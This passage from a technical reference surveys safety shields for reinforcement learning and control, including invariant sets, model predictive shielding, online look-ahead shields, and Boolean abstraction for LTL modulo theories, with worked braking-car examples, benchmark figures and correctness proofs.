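2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

A system that starts with E ≤ 0 therefore keeps E ≤ 0 and never reaches an unsafe state. The states with E ≤ 0 form a controlled invariant set, in which the program supplies the action. The designer chooses the maximum degree of E, and an optimisation solver searches for its coefficients.

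For the braking car, E = v²/2 − d meets all three conditions if the car starts with d ≥ v²/2. Full braking lowers E by ½ at speeds of 1 or more, and by v²/2 at lower speeds. But at speed 2.5 this set requires a distance of at least 3.125, so a shield based on it would reject the car at d = 2.3, as the coarse grid did.

If the method cannot find one program and polynomial for all the initial states, it divides those states into parts and looks for a separate pair for each. It needed three pairs for a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright. The search may never finish, and a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

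In the online loop, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the invariant set, the shield allows the action; otherwise it uses the program's action. This check requires predicting one state and evaluating a few polynomials.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 15 control problems, with 1,000 simulated runs for each. The unshielded networks failed in eight of the problems, and the shields prevented every failure. The network for the 23-degree pendulum failed 60 times without a shield, and the shield intervened only 65 times in five million steps. The largest problem had 18 state variables, so a grid with only ten cells per variable would need 10¹⁸ cells. The shield for this problem intervened 93,703 times, and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary.

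A higher degree allows a larger invariant set but makes verification slower. For a line of eight cars, raising the degree from 2 to 4 cut interventions from 43,952 to 37,990 but increased verification time from 173 to 540 seconds. With degree 8, the solver found no invariant set within two hours.

The proof applies to a model that moves in small time steps and uses polynomials in place of other functions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of calculating the steps can approximate strongly nonlinear systems poorly.

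### Certified fallbacks

Large invariant sets are hard to compute. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the computation required by the usual method for general nonlinear systems grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A certified fallback needs only a small invariant set, in which the designer proves offline that a backup controller keeps the system safe. Online, the policy may act only if the backup controller could still bring the system to that set.

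The *Simplex architecture* from control engineering is the forerunner of this approach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an advanced controller that normally runs the system and a simpler, verified controller that takes over whenever the next state would lie outside the region where the verified controller's guarantee holds. The system therefore never leaves that region. If the region contains only states close to a standstill, the robot can hardly move.

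Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, allows the system to leave the region as long as it can get back. The backup controller in *model predictive shielding* has two parts. An *equilibrium policy* keeps the robot near a state of rest, such as standing upright, and Bastani computes an invariant set for it offline. A *recovery policy* tries to bring a moving robot to such a state. A state is *recoverable* if the backup can get from there to the invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. At every time step, the shield does the following:

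1. It predicts the state to which the policy's action would lead.
2. It simulates the backup from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the state is recoverable, it executes the policy's action. Otherwise it executes the backup's action.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. From a recoverable state, the policy acts only if the next state is recoverable too. If the backup acts instead, it moves the system one step along a path that leads safely to the invariant set.

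For the car, the backup is full braking, and the invariant set can consist of only the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall. Suppose that at d = 5, v = 2.5 the policy proposes to keep the speed. The shield predicts d = 2.5, v = 2.5, simulates braking from there and finds that the car stops three steps later, 0.5 units from the wall, so it allows the action. If the policy proposes to accelerate, the shield predicts d = 1.5, v = 3.5. The simulated car cannot brake from there without hitting the wall, so the real car brakes now instead. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a backup that halts works only from states with enough distance to the obstacle. The online simulation checks for this distance without a formula such as D(v).

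Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be another neural network, because a bad one fails the simulated test more often, which only makes the shield intervene earlier. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can stop it and use the backup.

Bastani argues against proving more offline because such a proof must cover every state from which the system might start. If a robot has to work in unfamiliar buildings, the state must include the positions of all possible obstacles, and the number of variables soon makes the proof infeasible. The online check covers only the obstacles actually present, but it assumes that the robot perceives them accurately.

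Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole, without letting the pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). The policy had trained on episodes of 200 steps, and in these it was safe even without a shield. When Bastani extended the episodes to 1,000 steps, almost all the states the unshielded policy visited were unsafe. With the shield, every state was safe at both episode lengths. A version of the shield without the recovery policy was equally safe, but the cart could not move far because it could not leave the invariant set.

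A certified fallback also guarantees realisability for the states it covers. The backup has a safe action in every recoverable state, so the shield cannot get stuck. But the backup has to meet all the requirements. The robot in the dead end cannot use the obvious backup of standing still, because one of its four rules forbids it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that shields can enforce more than staying within a set of safe states, including requirements with deadlines.

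Bastani's shield simulates the future exactly, so the dynamics must be known and free of randomness. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extended the method to random dynamics, but Goodall and Belardinelli object that it relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee. Their own method, *recovery-based shielding*, learns the dynamics as the system runs. They assume that the designer has a linear backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller, whatever the disturbances. The rest of the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state and estimates the prediction's uncertainty.

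The online check simulates the policy's action followed by the backup, and for each step it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The policy may act only if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. The error probabilities add up over time, so with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 1 − 1,000/10,000 = 90%. This guarantee depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being correct. Early in training they were not, and some safety violations occurred. By the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety of 100% on all ten tasks.

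One of the tasks was Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose state has 11 variables. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but only because the shield replaced the learned policy with the backup controller at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli say that verifying large enough invariant sets for such systems remains an open problem. They derived Hopper's backup controller from the simulator's dynamics, so the method still needed some prior knowledge of the system. Other researchers compute the invariant set from data.

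### Looking ahead online

Könighofer and colleagues do even more of the analysis online. They developed *online shielding* for finite models with too many states to analyse in advance, so their shield computes safety only for states that the agent is about to reach. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor does not have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. While it drives, the shield calculates the risk of each direction as TempestPy does, but only over the next k steps. It then blocks any direction that is much riskier than the safest one.

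*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, describes two differences from model predictive shielding. The calculation finishes before the agent has to decide, which prevents delays. It also rates all the actions instead of switching to a backup, so the agent can choose among the safe ones.

Looking ahead also avoids having to list all the real-valued states. If the car's position and speed are known and it has three actions per step, it can reach at most 3ᵏ states in k steps.

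The case against exhaustive offline analysis is that it covers many states the agent will never visit and requires a complete model of the environment in advance. Könighofer and colleagues tested their alternative, an online shield, on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which the state includes the positions of both snakes' bodies. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. For a similar problem, other researchers had needed about six hours to compute an offline shield that looked only 10 steps ahead. In one experiment, a snake that trained with a 15-step online shield never lost a game by colliding.

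However, this comparison is between the time for one decision and the time for all decisions in a different game. Offline calculation also takes place before deployment, when a delay does no harm. Online, delays matter, and in *Snake* the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time and recommend the method only for agents that can wait, which would include a robot at a junction but not a car heading for a wall.

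A more serious weakness is that the shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The shield built from the safety game rejected accelerating at d = 9, v = 3, but a three-step look-ahead would allow it, because the crash happens in the fourth step. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may end up in a state where every action is risky. Their shield then allows the least risky action, which may still be unsafe.

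For the car, the look-ahead is long enough if it includes the time needed to stop, because a stopped car remains safe. But this argument covers every state the car could be in, so it has to be made offline.

The online shield also has to stay on after training. When Könighofer and colleagues switched it off, an agent trained with it won 698 out of 1,000 games, while an agent trained without it won 870. With the shield on, both agents won more than 900.

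### Corrections in real numbers

Continuous actions cause a different difficulty because the hardware shields of 2015 had true-or-false outputs. A designer could replace each numerical comparison in a requirement with a true-or-false variable and build the same kind of shield, but the shield might then output a combination of values that no number can satisfy.

*Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an engine controller. The relative error μ in the engine's air-fuel mixture must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. Let A stand for |μ| < 0.2 and B for |μ| < 0.02. A true-or-false shield may correct the controller's output to "A false, B true", which is impossible because |μ| cannot be both at least 0.2 and less than 0.02.

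Wu and colleagues prevent this by adding constraints to the safety game before solving it. A solver determines which combinations of comparisons real numbers can satisfy. If a combination of corrected outputs has no solution, the game counts it as a loss for the shield, so a winning strategy never uses it. Input combinations with no solution cannot occur, so the game treats them as harmless, which gives the shield more freedom elsewhere.

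In rare cases, whether a solution exists also depends on the input values. Wu and colleagues then use a solver to check the formula ∀I ∃O φ(I, O), where I is the inputs and O is the corrected outputs. This is the one-step realisability condition from the start of this reference, applied to real numbers.

The offline phase thus guarantees that suitable values exist, and the online loop finds them. When the shield corrects an output, it first extrapolates from recent values and checks whether the result meets the requirements. If not, it uses *linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, to find the permitted value closest to the recent average, so that the output does not jump. Wu and colleagues built shields for 13 sets of requirements from seven applications, including cruise control, drones and blood glucose control. Each shield took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds to build and computed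 a correction in less than half a millisecond.

The method treats the controlled system as a black box and cannot derive when a car has to start braking, so the designer has to put that rule into the requirements. Linear programming also limits the requirements to linear comparisons, in which variables are multiplied only by constants. The car's stopping rule fits this form if its speed has an upper limit. For speeds up to 4, d ≥ D(v) holds exactly when d is at least each of 0, v − 1, 2v − 3 and 3v − 6.

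But a rule that keeps a robot at least 2 metres from a post, x² + y² ≥ 4, is not linear. The designer would have to draw a polygon around the circle and keep the robot outside it, which also rules out the safe positions between the circle and the polygon.

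## Deciding realisability over the real numbers (2023)

The shields of Wu and colleagues are based on a game with true-or-false moves, and extra constraints stop the controller from choosing a combination that no number satisfies. Often, though, the input determines which combinations are possible. For example, if a requirement compares an output y with 1 and with an input x, then "y is above 1 and below x" has a solution when x is 3 but not when x is 0. A true-or-false game gives the right answer only if it includes which combinations each input allows.

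Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, showed how to compute this information exactly. Their procedure always finishes and accepts every kind of LTL requirement. Earlier methods for numerical requirements covered only some kinds and could run forever, according to *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023).

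### Requirements about numbers

In ordinary LTL, the basic statements are simply true or false at each step. *LTL modulo theories* replaces them with comparisons between numbers, such as "distance is above 2.5", and keeps the temporal operators unchanged. A *theory* fixes which numbers the variables stand for and which operations the comparisons may use. Rodríguez and Sánchez use two theories, one of whole numbers with addition and one of real numbers with addition and multiplication. The second allows rules such as x² + y² ≥ 4, which the linear programming of Wu and colleagues could not handle.

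The designer assigns each variable either to the environment, as with sensor readings, or to the controller. The environment and the controller take turns as in the finite games, but both may now have infinitely many moves to choose from.

In Rodríguez and Sánchez's main example, the environment picks x, the controller picks y, and two rules apply at every step:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
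- If x is at least 2, the current y must be below x.

As a formula, this is

G( (x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x) ).

The formula is unrealisable over the whole numbers because the environment can win in two moves. It first plays 1, so the next y must be above 1. It then plays 2, so that same y must also be below 2, and no whole number lies between 1 and 2. The formula is realisable over the real numbers because the controller can win by always playing 1.5, which is above 1 and below every x that is at least 2.

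The formula contains only three different comparisons: x < 2, y > 1 and y < x (x ≥ 2 is the negation of x < 2). The players' numbers affect whether the requirement is met only by making each comparison true or false. A formula with n comparisons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of true and false, so this one has at most eight. The infinite game can therefore be reduced to a finite one, provided that an algorithm can determine which patterns the controller can produce for each input.

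### From numbers to cases

Rodríguez and Sánchez call their translation *Boolean abstraction*. It begins by replacing each comparison with a true-or-false variable. With a for x < 2, b for y > 1 and c for y < x, the example becomes

G( (a → X b) ∧ (¬a → c) ).

This formula alone is too easy for the controller to satisfy, because the controller could win by keeping b and c true forever, even over the whole numbers. The replacement omits the fact that no whole number is both above 1 and below x when x is 2. The rest of the method adds such facts back.

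A *choice* assigns true or false to each comparison. For a choice k, let fₖ(x, y) be the formula that holds when x and y produce exactly this assignment. After the environment picks x, the controller can produce the assignment if ∃y fₖ(x, y) and cannot if ∀y ¬fₖ(x, y).

A *reaction* divides all the choices into a set P of available ones and a set A of unavailable ones. It is *valid* if some input leaves the controller exactly the choices in P, which means that there is an x such that

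- ∃y fₖ(x, y) for every choice k in P, and
- ∀y ¬fₖ(x, y) for every choice k in A.

An SMT solver, which decides whether a formula about numbers has a solution, can test this condition. Each valid reaction corresponds to one set of inputs whose members all leave the controller the same choices. The table shows these sets for the example, with the combinations of y > 1 and y < x that the controller can produce in each.

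| Numbers | Input | y > 1 and y < x | y > 1 and y ≥ x | y ≤ 1 and y < x | y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | x ≤ 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Whole | x = 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Whole | x ≥ 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Real | x ≤ 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Real | 1 < x < 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Real | x ≥ 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Over the whole numbers, x = 2 is a separate case because it is the only input for which y can lie neither between 1 and x nor between x and 1. Over the real numbers, inputs between 1 and 2 leave the same combinations as inputs from 2 upwards. They are still a separate case because they satisfy x < 2, and the two rules apply to them differently.

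The comparisons determine the boundaries of these cases, and every input in a case gives the controller the same choices, so the translation preserves everything that matters to the requirement. The shield does not have to assume the worst point in a case, whereas it would have to for a grid cell.

The method next adds one true-or-false variable for each case. The environment controls these variables and must make exactly one of them true at each step. A further formula lists the patterns that each case allows. If e₂ stands for the case x = 2, its part of the formula is

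e₂ → ( (¬a ∧ b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c) ).

The controller formally sets a, b and c, even though a stands for a comparison that involves only the environment's x. Setting a gives the controller no extra power, because all the patterns that each case allows have the same value of a.

The translated requirement and the added formula together form an ordinary LTL specification, and any standard tool can decide, without arithmetic, whether it is realisable. Rodríguez and Sánchez used Strix. The translation does not change the temporal operators, so a translated safety requirement is still a safety requirement and the faster algorithms for safety games still apply.

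In the whole-number version, the environment first picks the case x ≤ 1. This makes a true, so b must be true at the next step. The environment then picks x = 2, which makes a false, so c must be true as well. When x = 2, either b or c can be true but not both, so the controller loses. In the real-number version, the controller can keep b true in every case and add c whenever x is at least 2, so it wins.

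### Why both games have the same winner

In the proof, the controller plays the two games side by side. Suppose first that it has a winning strategy for the true-or-false game. When the environment picks a number x, the controller finds the case that contains x and enters it as the environment's move in the true-or-false game. The winning strategy gives a pattern that the case allows. By the definition of the case, some y produces this pattern, so the controller plays that y. The comparisons then have the same truth values in both games at every step. Since the requirement depends only on these values, the controller also wins the game with numbers.

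Now suppose the controller can win the game with numbers. When the environment picks a case in the true-or-false game, the controller takes some x from that case. Such an x exists because the reaction is valid. The controller finds the y its numerical strategy would play and answers with the resulting pattern. The case allows this pattern, and the truth values again agree. The controller can therefore win one game exactly when it can win the other.

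Both directions need every case to allow at least one pattern. This always holds, because any x and y give the comparisons some truth values.

Realisability is therefore *decidable* for every theory whose "exists-forall" formulas are decidable. Decidable means that an algorithm always gives the correct answer in finite time, and exists-forall formulas are those in which all the "there is" quantifiers come before all the "for every" quantifiers. The test for a valid reaction has this form because it looks for one x, and one y for each available choice, such that no y produces an unavailable choice. Algorithms can decide such formulas for whole numbers with addition and for real numbers with addition and multiplication. The theorem does not cover requirements that contain sines or cosines.

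The main advantage of Boolean abstraction over grids and invariant sets is that its negative answers are reliable. If it returns "unrealisable", no controller can meet the requirement as the designer wrote it. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that a 2013 approach combining an LTL tool with an arithmetic checker could not decide realisability precisely because it overestimated what the controller can do.

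### Rounding can hide a failure

A designer who checked the example with whole numbers, perhaps because the tools for finite games are easier to use, would find a conflict that does not exist over the real numbers. This mistake wastes time but is not dangerous. Rounding can also lead the designer to miss a conflict that does exist over the real numbers.

Rodríguez and Sánchez give a variant of the example in which y only has to be at most x, instead of below x, when x is at least 2. The controller wins this variant in both theories by always playing 2. Suppose the designer now adds a rule that calls for a high output at low readings and a low output at high readings:

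- If x is below 2, y must be at least 3.
- If x is above 1, y must be at most 2.

The extended requirement is still realisable over the whole numbers. No whole number is both above 1 and below 2, so the two conditions never apply together. The controller can set y to 3 when x is at most 1 and to 2 otherwise, which also meets the earlier rules. But a sensor that returns real numbers can report 1.5. Both conditions then apply, and no y is both at least 3 and at most 2. A shield that passed the whole-number check would have no valid output for this reading.

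Rounding to tenths would reveal this conflict, since 1.5 is a multiple of 0.1. It would miss the same conflict if the thresholds were 1.98 and 1.92 instead of 2 and 1, because no multiple of 0.1 lies between them. The check over the real numbers finds the overlap however narrow it is.

The theory has to match what the hardware can do as well as what the sensors can report. In the original example, the controller wins by answering 1.5, which it can't do if the motor accepts only whole-number commands. In that case the environment wins again by playing 1 and then 2, even if its readings are real numbers.

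### The cost of finding the cases

With n comparisons there are 2ⁿ choices. Each choice is either available or unavailable, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ candidate reactions. The simplest algorithm tests them all, which takes 256 queries to the SMT solver for three comparisons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six.

Rodríguez and Sánchez avoid most of these queries in two ways. First, one contradiction rules out many candidates. In the example, x ≥ 2, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x can never all hold, so every candidate that lists this pattern as available is invalid, and a single query can eliminate 128 of the 256 candidates. Second, the algorithm can ignore inputs that only help the controller. Over the whole numbers, x ≥ 3 allows the same patterns as x = 2 and one more. The environment never gains by choosing x ≥ 3, so the translated game can omit it.

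A SAT solver, which finds solutions to true-or-false formulas, keeps track of the remaining candidates and proposes the next one. In the fastest version of the algorithm, whenever a candidate is invalid, a second search inside the first looks for small parts of it that are contradictory on their own, because a smaller contradiction eliminates more candidates.

The table shows the average times for a series of artificial specifications with two variables. A dash means that the algorithm gave no result.

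| Comparisons | Candidate reactions | All candidates | Single search | Nested search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.21 s | 0.24 s | 0.18 s |
| 3 | 256 | 3.42 s | 2.69 s | 1.24 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,842 s | 109 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | – | 7,151 s | 69 s |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – | – | 402 s |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | – | – | 3,596 s |

For six comparisons, the nested search made 4,792 queries in the outer loop and 9,941 in the inner one. Testing every candidate at the speed of the four-comparison run would have taken about 25 billion years. Each added comparison still made the nested search take between 4 and 13 times as long. The choice of theory made little difference. In a separate test with six comparisons, the search took 679 seconds over the whole numbers and 723 seconds over the real numbers.

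A realistic specification has more than seven comparisons, but they rarely all depend on one another. The algorithm can treat groups of comparisons separately if they share no variables, so the running time depends mostly on the largest group. Rodríguez and Sánchez tried this on six specifications inspired by industrial systems, including a freight lift, a driverless train and an electric vehicle charger. The largest group, from the train, had 12 comparisons and took 6,571 seconds.

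It is hard to tell how demanding that group was. The paper's appendix assigns all four of the group's variables to the controller. That should leave only one case, because there is no input to react to, but the results list 104. The reported times also somewhat overstate the method's speed, since each is for the fastest of several settings. Individual runs varied too, and the slowest run with five comparisons took almost three times as long as the average.

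Once the cases were known, Strix decided each translated specification in under 7 seconds, and the number of cases hardly affected its time. The arithmetic used to find the cases took most of the time, but the designer has to repeat it only when the comparisons change. Rearranging the temporal operators around the same comparisons doesn't change the cases.

In 2025 Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, removed most of this cost by not computing all the cases in advance. Their algorithm does the following:

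1. It replaces the comparisons with true-or-false variables and adds no constraints.
2. It has an LTL tool solve the resulting game and produce a winning strategy for one of the players.
3. It checks with an SMT solver whether real values can carry out every move of that strategy.
4. If they can, the answer is final. If not, the algorithm adds a constraint that rules out the impossible move, and solves the game again.

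In the whole-number example, the tool may first find that the controller wins by keeping y > 1 and y < x true forever. The check then finds that no y satisfies both when x is 2 or less. With that constraint added, the environment wins. The algorithm always terminates for the requirements that the 2023 method accepts, and in practice it needs only a few of the possible constraints. It took 1 second for the group of 12 comparisons and 2 seconds for all 26 of the train's comparisons without dividing them into groups. The older method had not finished the full set after 12 hours.

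### No comparisons between time steps

The one major restriction of the 2023 method is that a comparison may not link values from different time steps. The method allows "the next y is above 1", because the comparison y > 1 involves only the next step, but it does not allow "the next y is above the current y", which involves two steps.

The translation depends on this restriction. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) explains that without terms for the next value of a variable, the numerical formulas at different steps are unrelated, so true-or-false statements can replace them. A controller can remember that x was below 2 at the last step, but it cannot use the fact that x was 1.3.

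In physical systems, values at one step are usually linked to values at the next. A limit on how much a speed can change in one step relates two consecutive speeds, and the braking car's next distance depends on its current one. Requirements that refer to the past can sometimes be rewritten to avoid such links, but a system's dynamics usually cannot.

Suppose the braking car's speed never exceeds 4. At each step the environment supplies the distance d and the speed v, and the controller outputs a new speed u that the car can reach in one step. To ensure that the car can still stop, the designer requires d − u ≥ D(u), where D is the stopping distance. The method can check this requirement because each comparison involves a single step. The requirement turns out to be unrealisable because the formula does not describe how the car moves, so the environment can supply d = 0 and v = 4 at any time.

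The designer can fix this by assuming that d ≥ D(v) at every step. Braking then always meets the requirement, and the check succeeds. But the assumption is true only because the controller's previous action left the car enough room, which is a link between two steps. Somebody still has to prove that link outside the logic, with the kind of argument that establishes a controlled invariant set. Boolean abstraction therefore settles whether the requirements conflict once the designer has expressed the effect of each action in terms of the current step, but it does not replace the earlier methods for systems with dynamics.

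Leaving out such links can also make a realisable requirement appear unrealisable. If x can never increase from one step to the next, the environment cannot play 1 and then 2, and the controller wins the original example even over the whole numbers. The 2023 method cannot express this assumption, so it still classifies the requirement as unrealisable.

### Why lifting the restriction costs decidability

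Comparisons such as "the next x equals x + 1" are enough to describe a program that stores its data in counters. A formula built from such comparisons can require the values to follow the program's instructions step by step until the program halts. An algorithm that always decided whether such a formula can be true would also decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this.

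In *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) studied which fragments of the logic have decidable satisfiability over finite sequences. Satisfiability is a simpler question than realisability because it has no opponent. In general, a search can find a satisfying sequence if one exists but may run forever if none does.

One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. At the start x is negative and y is 1. At each step y must increase and x must not increase, until the two are equal. They can never be equal, because x stays below 0 and y stays above it. But a search that extends the sequence one step at a time never reaches a contradiction, so it continues each time it finds that x and y are not yet equal.

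Geatti and colleagues add a rule that can stop such a search. After each step, the algorithm summarises everything the past implies about the current values. In the example, the summary is "x is below 0 and y is above 1" after the first step and every later step. Since the search is making no progress, the algorithm abandons it. The rule guarantees an answer whenever a formula can produce only finitely many different summaries.

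This is always the case for formulas that do not compare values from different steps, so satisfiability is decidable for them. It also holds for some formulas that do, for example if the comparisons reach back only a limited distance. These decidability results do not carry over directly to shields, since an environment that chooses some of the values makes the problem harder. Undecidability does carry over, because realisability is the same as satisfiability when the controller chooses every value. Rodríguez and colleagues use this to show that realisability is undecidable once comparisons can link different steps.

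### Solvers without a guaranteed answer

A program can still solve many instances of an undecidable problem quickly. Several groups have built solvers for games with infinitely many states, in which numbers can carry over from one step to the next. These solvers can represent the car's motion directly, but none can guarantee an answer for every specification.

Rodríguez and colleagues extended their 2025 algorithm to requirements that refer to previous values. The extension replaces each such reference with a new variable that the environment controls. This makes the environment too strong, because it can give the variable a value that differs from the true previous one. If the controller wins anyway, the requirement is realisable. If the environment wins, the algorithm checks whether its moves agree with the values that the players actually chose, and adds a constraint if they do not.

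In one of the paper's examples, x always stays below 10 and the controller must choose each y to be greater than the next x. It can do this by choosing 11 every time. In the first translation, however, the environment wins because it can act as if the previous y were 9. The algorithm then adds the constraint that the previous y can be below 10 only if the controller chose a number below 10, and the controller wins. For other specifications, the algorithm may keep adding constraints forever. It always terminates if the numbers have a fixed range, as 32-bit integers do, although the theoretical limit on the number of rounds can be very large.

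On a set of 52 test problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each, this algorithm solved 20. An earlier tool by Philippe Heim and Rayna Dimitrova solved 39. The new algorithm solved three problems that none of the other tools could solve and one that they could not express. None of the tools, including the new one, could solve another four. Success thus depends heavily on the problem, and a designer has reason to try another solver if the first one fails on a specification.

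Many tools in this comparison use a language in which the controller picks each new value from a fixed list of assignments, such as "increase x by 1". Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this suits generating programs but not shielding. A shield should be able to accept any speed in a safe range, but an assignment prescribes one exact value.

*Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) is a more general tool. Its input language lets a designer combine games with infinitely many states and temporal formulas in one problem description. For example, a designer could model a robot's dynamics as a game and write its safety rules as formulas. Issy then applies a portfolio of algorithms to the problem. In the same year, Shaun Azzopardi and colleagues published a method for infinite-state games that covers all of LTL.

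*Acceleration* is an important technique in this field. The deletion algorithm for safety games may need infinitely many rounds when the numbers have no upper limit. Suppose a tank loses one litre per step and nothing can refill it. The tank runs dry from every starting level, but each round shows this for only one more litre. Acceleration replaces the endless rounds with a single proof that the level keeps falling until it reaches zero. Finding such a proof automatically is the difficult part. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2026) continues this line of work.

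If the requirements compare values only within one time step, Boolean abstraction and its 2025 successor will give an answer, given enough time and memory. If the requirements have to include the dynamics, an infinite-state solver may prove more with less manual work. But if that solver runs out of time, the designer does not know whether the requirements conflict or the solver needed longer.

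## From the offline proof to the running shield (2024)

When Boolean abstraction returns "realisable", some controller can always meet the requirements. A running shield needs more than this result because it has to supply replacement actions as numbers, such as a speed of 0.3 metres per second.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build such a shield from the offline check's results. The check has already sorted all inputs into finitely many cases and listed the patterns of true and false comparisons that the controller can produce in each. A synthesis tool for ordinary LTL can then compute both a verdict and winning moves for the true-or-false game. The shield combines the cases and the winning moves with a solver that turns patterns back into numbers.

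### One step of the online loop

The paper's example has two rules about whole numbers. The environment supplies x, and the policy proposes y.

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x.

The rules are realisable because the controller can always choose y = 10. They contain the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x, which give three cases. The table shows the combinations of y > 9 and y ≤ x that the controller can produce in each case.

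| Input | y > 9 and y ≤ x | y > 9 and y > x | y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 and y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| x ≥ 10 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The shield also has to remember whether the previous input was below 10, because in that case the current y must be above 9. At each time step it does the following:

1. A component called the *partitioner* finds the case that contains x.
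2. The shield looks up which patterns the winning region allows for this case and the current memory.
3. It works out which pattern the proposed y produces. If the pattern is allowed, y passes unchanged.
4. If not, the shield picks an allowed pattern, and a component called the *provider* uses an SMT solver to find a number that produces it.
5. The shield updates its memory.

The partitioner and the provider come from *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1*, which used them in a controller that generates all its own outputs. The shield also tests outputs proposed by another controller.

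Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the policy proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11.

| Step | Input x | Condition on y | Proposal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | y ≤ 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | y ≤ 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | none | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | y > 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | y > 9 and y ≤ 10 | 11 | 10 |

The shield changes only the last proposal. At step 5 the input falls into the case x ≥ 10, and the previous input was 5, so the only allowed pattern is "y > 9 and y ≤ x". The proposal, 11, matches "y > 9 and y > x" instead, so the provider looks for a whole number above 9 and at most 10. The only one is 10.

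In this example, the allowed outputs follow directly from the rules. For other requirements, the winning region also excludes patterns that break no rule yet but lead to a losing state, such as accelerating at d = 9, v = 3 in the braking-car example.

### Why a replacement always exists

An SMT solver can also report that a problem has no solution. If the provider ever received that answer, the robot would have no action to execute. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this cannot happen, and their proof combines three facts about the offline phase:

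- Every input belongs to exactly one case.
- In every state of the winning region, at least one pattern is allowed for every case.
- For every input in a case, some output produces each of the patterns listed for that case.

The last fact is true by definition. An input x belongs to a case only if ∃y fₖ(x, y) holds for every pattern k on the case's list, where fₖ is the formula that describes pattern k. The shield picks k from this list, so there is a y that satisfies fₖ(x, y) for the provider to find.

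The provider's problem is also much easier than the offline one, because the provider only has to find one suitable y for a specific x, while the offline phase had to cover every possible x.

### The guarantee as an induction

The correctness theorem covers any policy, however badly trained. If the requirements are realisable safety properties, the policy and the shield together never violate them. The proof shows by induction that, at the start of each time step, the shield is in the winning region and no requirement has been violated.

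At the first step, the claim holds because a realisable requirement has a winning initial state. Suppose it holds at some step, and the environment supplies an input. The partitioner identifies the input's case, and the winning region allows at least one pattern for that case. The shield executes the proposal if its pattern is allowed, and otherwise executes a replacement whose pattern is allowed. An allowed pattern breaks no requirement and leads to another state in the winning region, so the claim also holds at the next step. A safety property can fail only at a definite step, so a requirement that fails at no step holds forever.

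*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of induction for environments that involve chance. The paper calls a shield *non-blocking* if the shield permits at least one choice at the start and every choice it permits leads only to situations where it again permits at least one. It proves that every non-blocking shield is realisable.

On a real machine, each step of the induction depends on five conditions:

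1. **The input lies in the verified domain.** The example's cases cover all whole numbers, but a sensor that reports 9.5 supplies an input that belongs to none of them. The same is true of a broken sensor that reports no number at all.
2. **The assumptions hold.** A designer may have proved the requirements realisable only under an assumption, for example that obstacles stand still. If somebody walks in front of the robot, the proof no longer covers what happens next. A failed assumption can also make a shield too cautious, according to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes monitoring the assumptions while the system runs.
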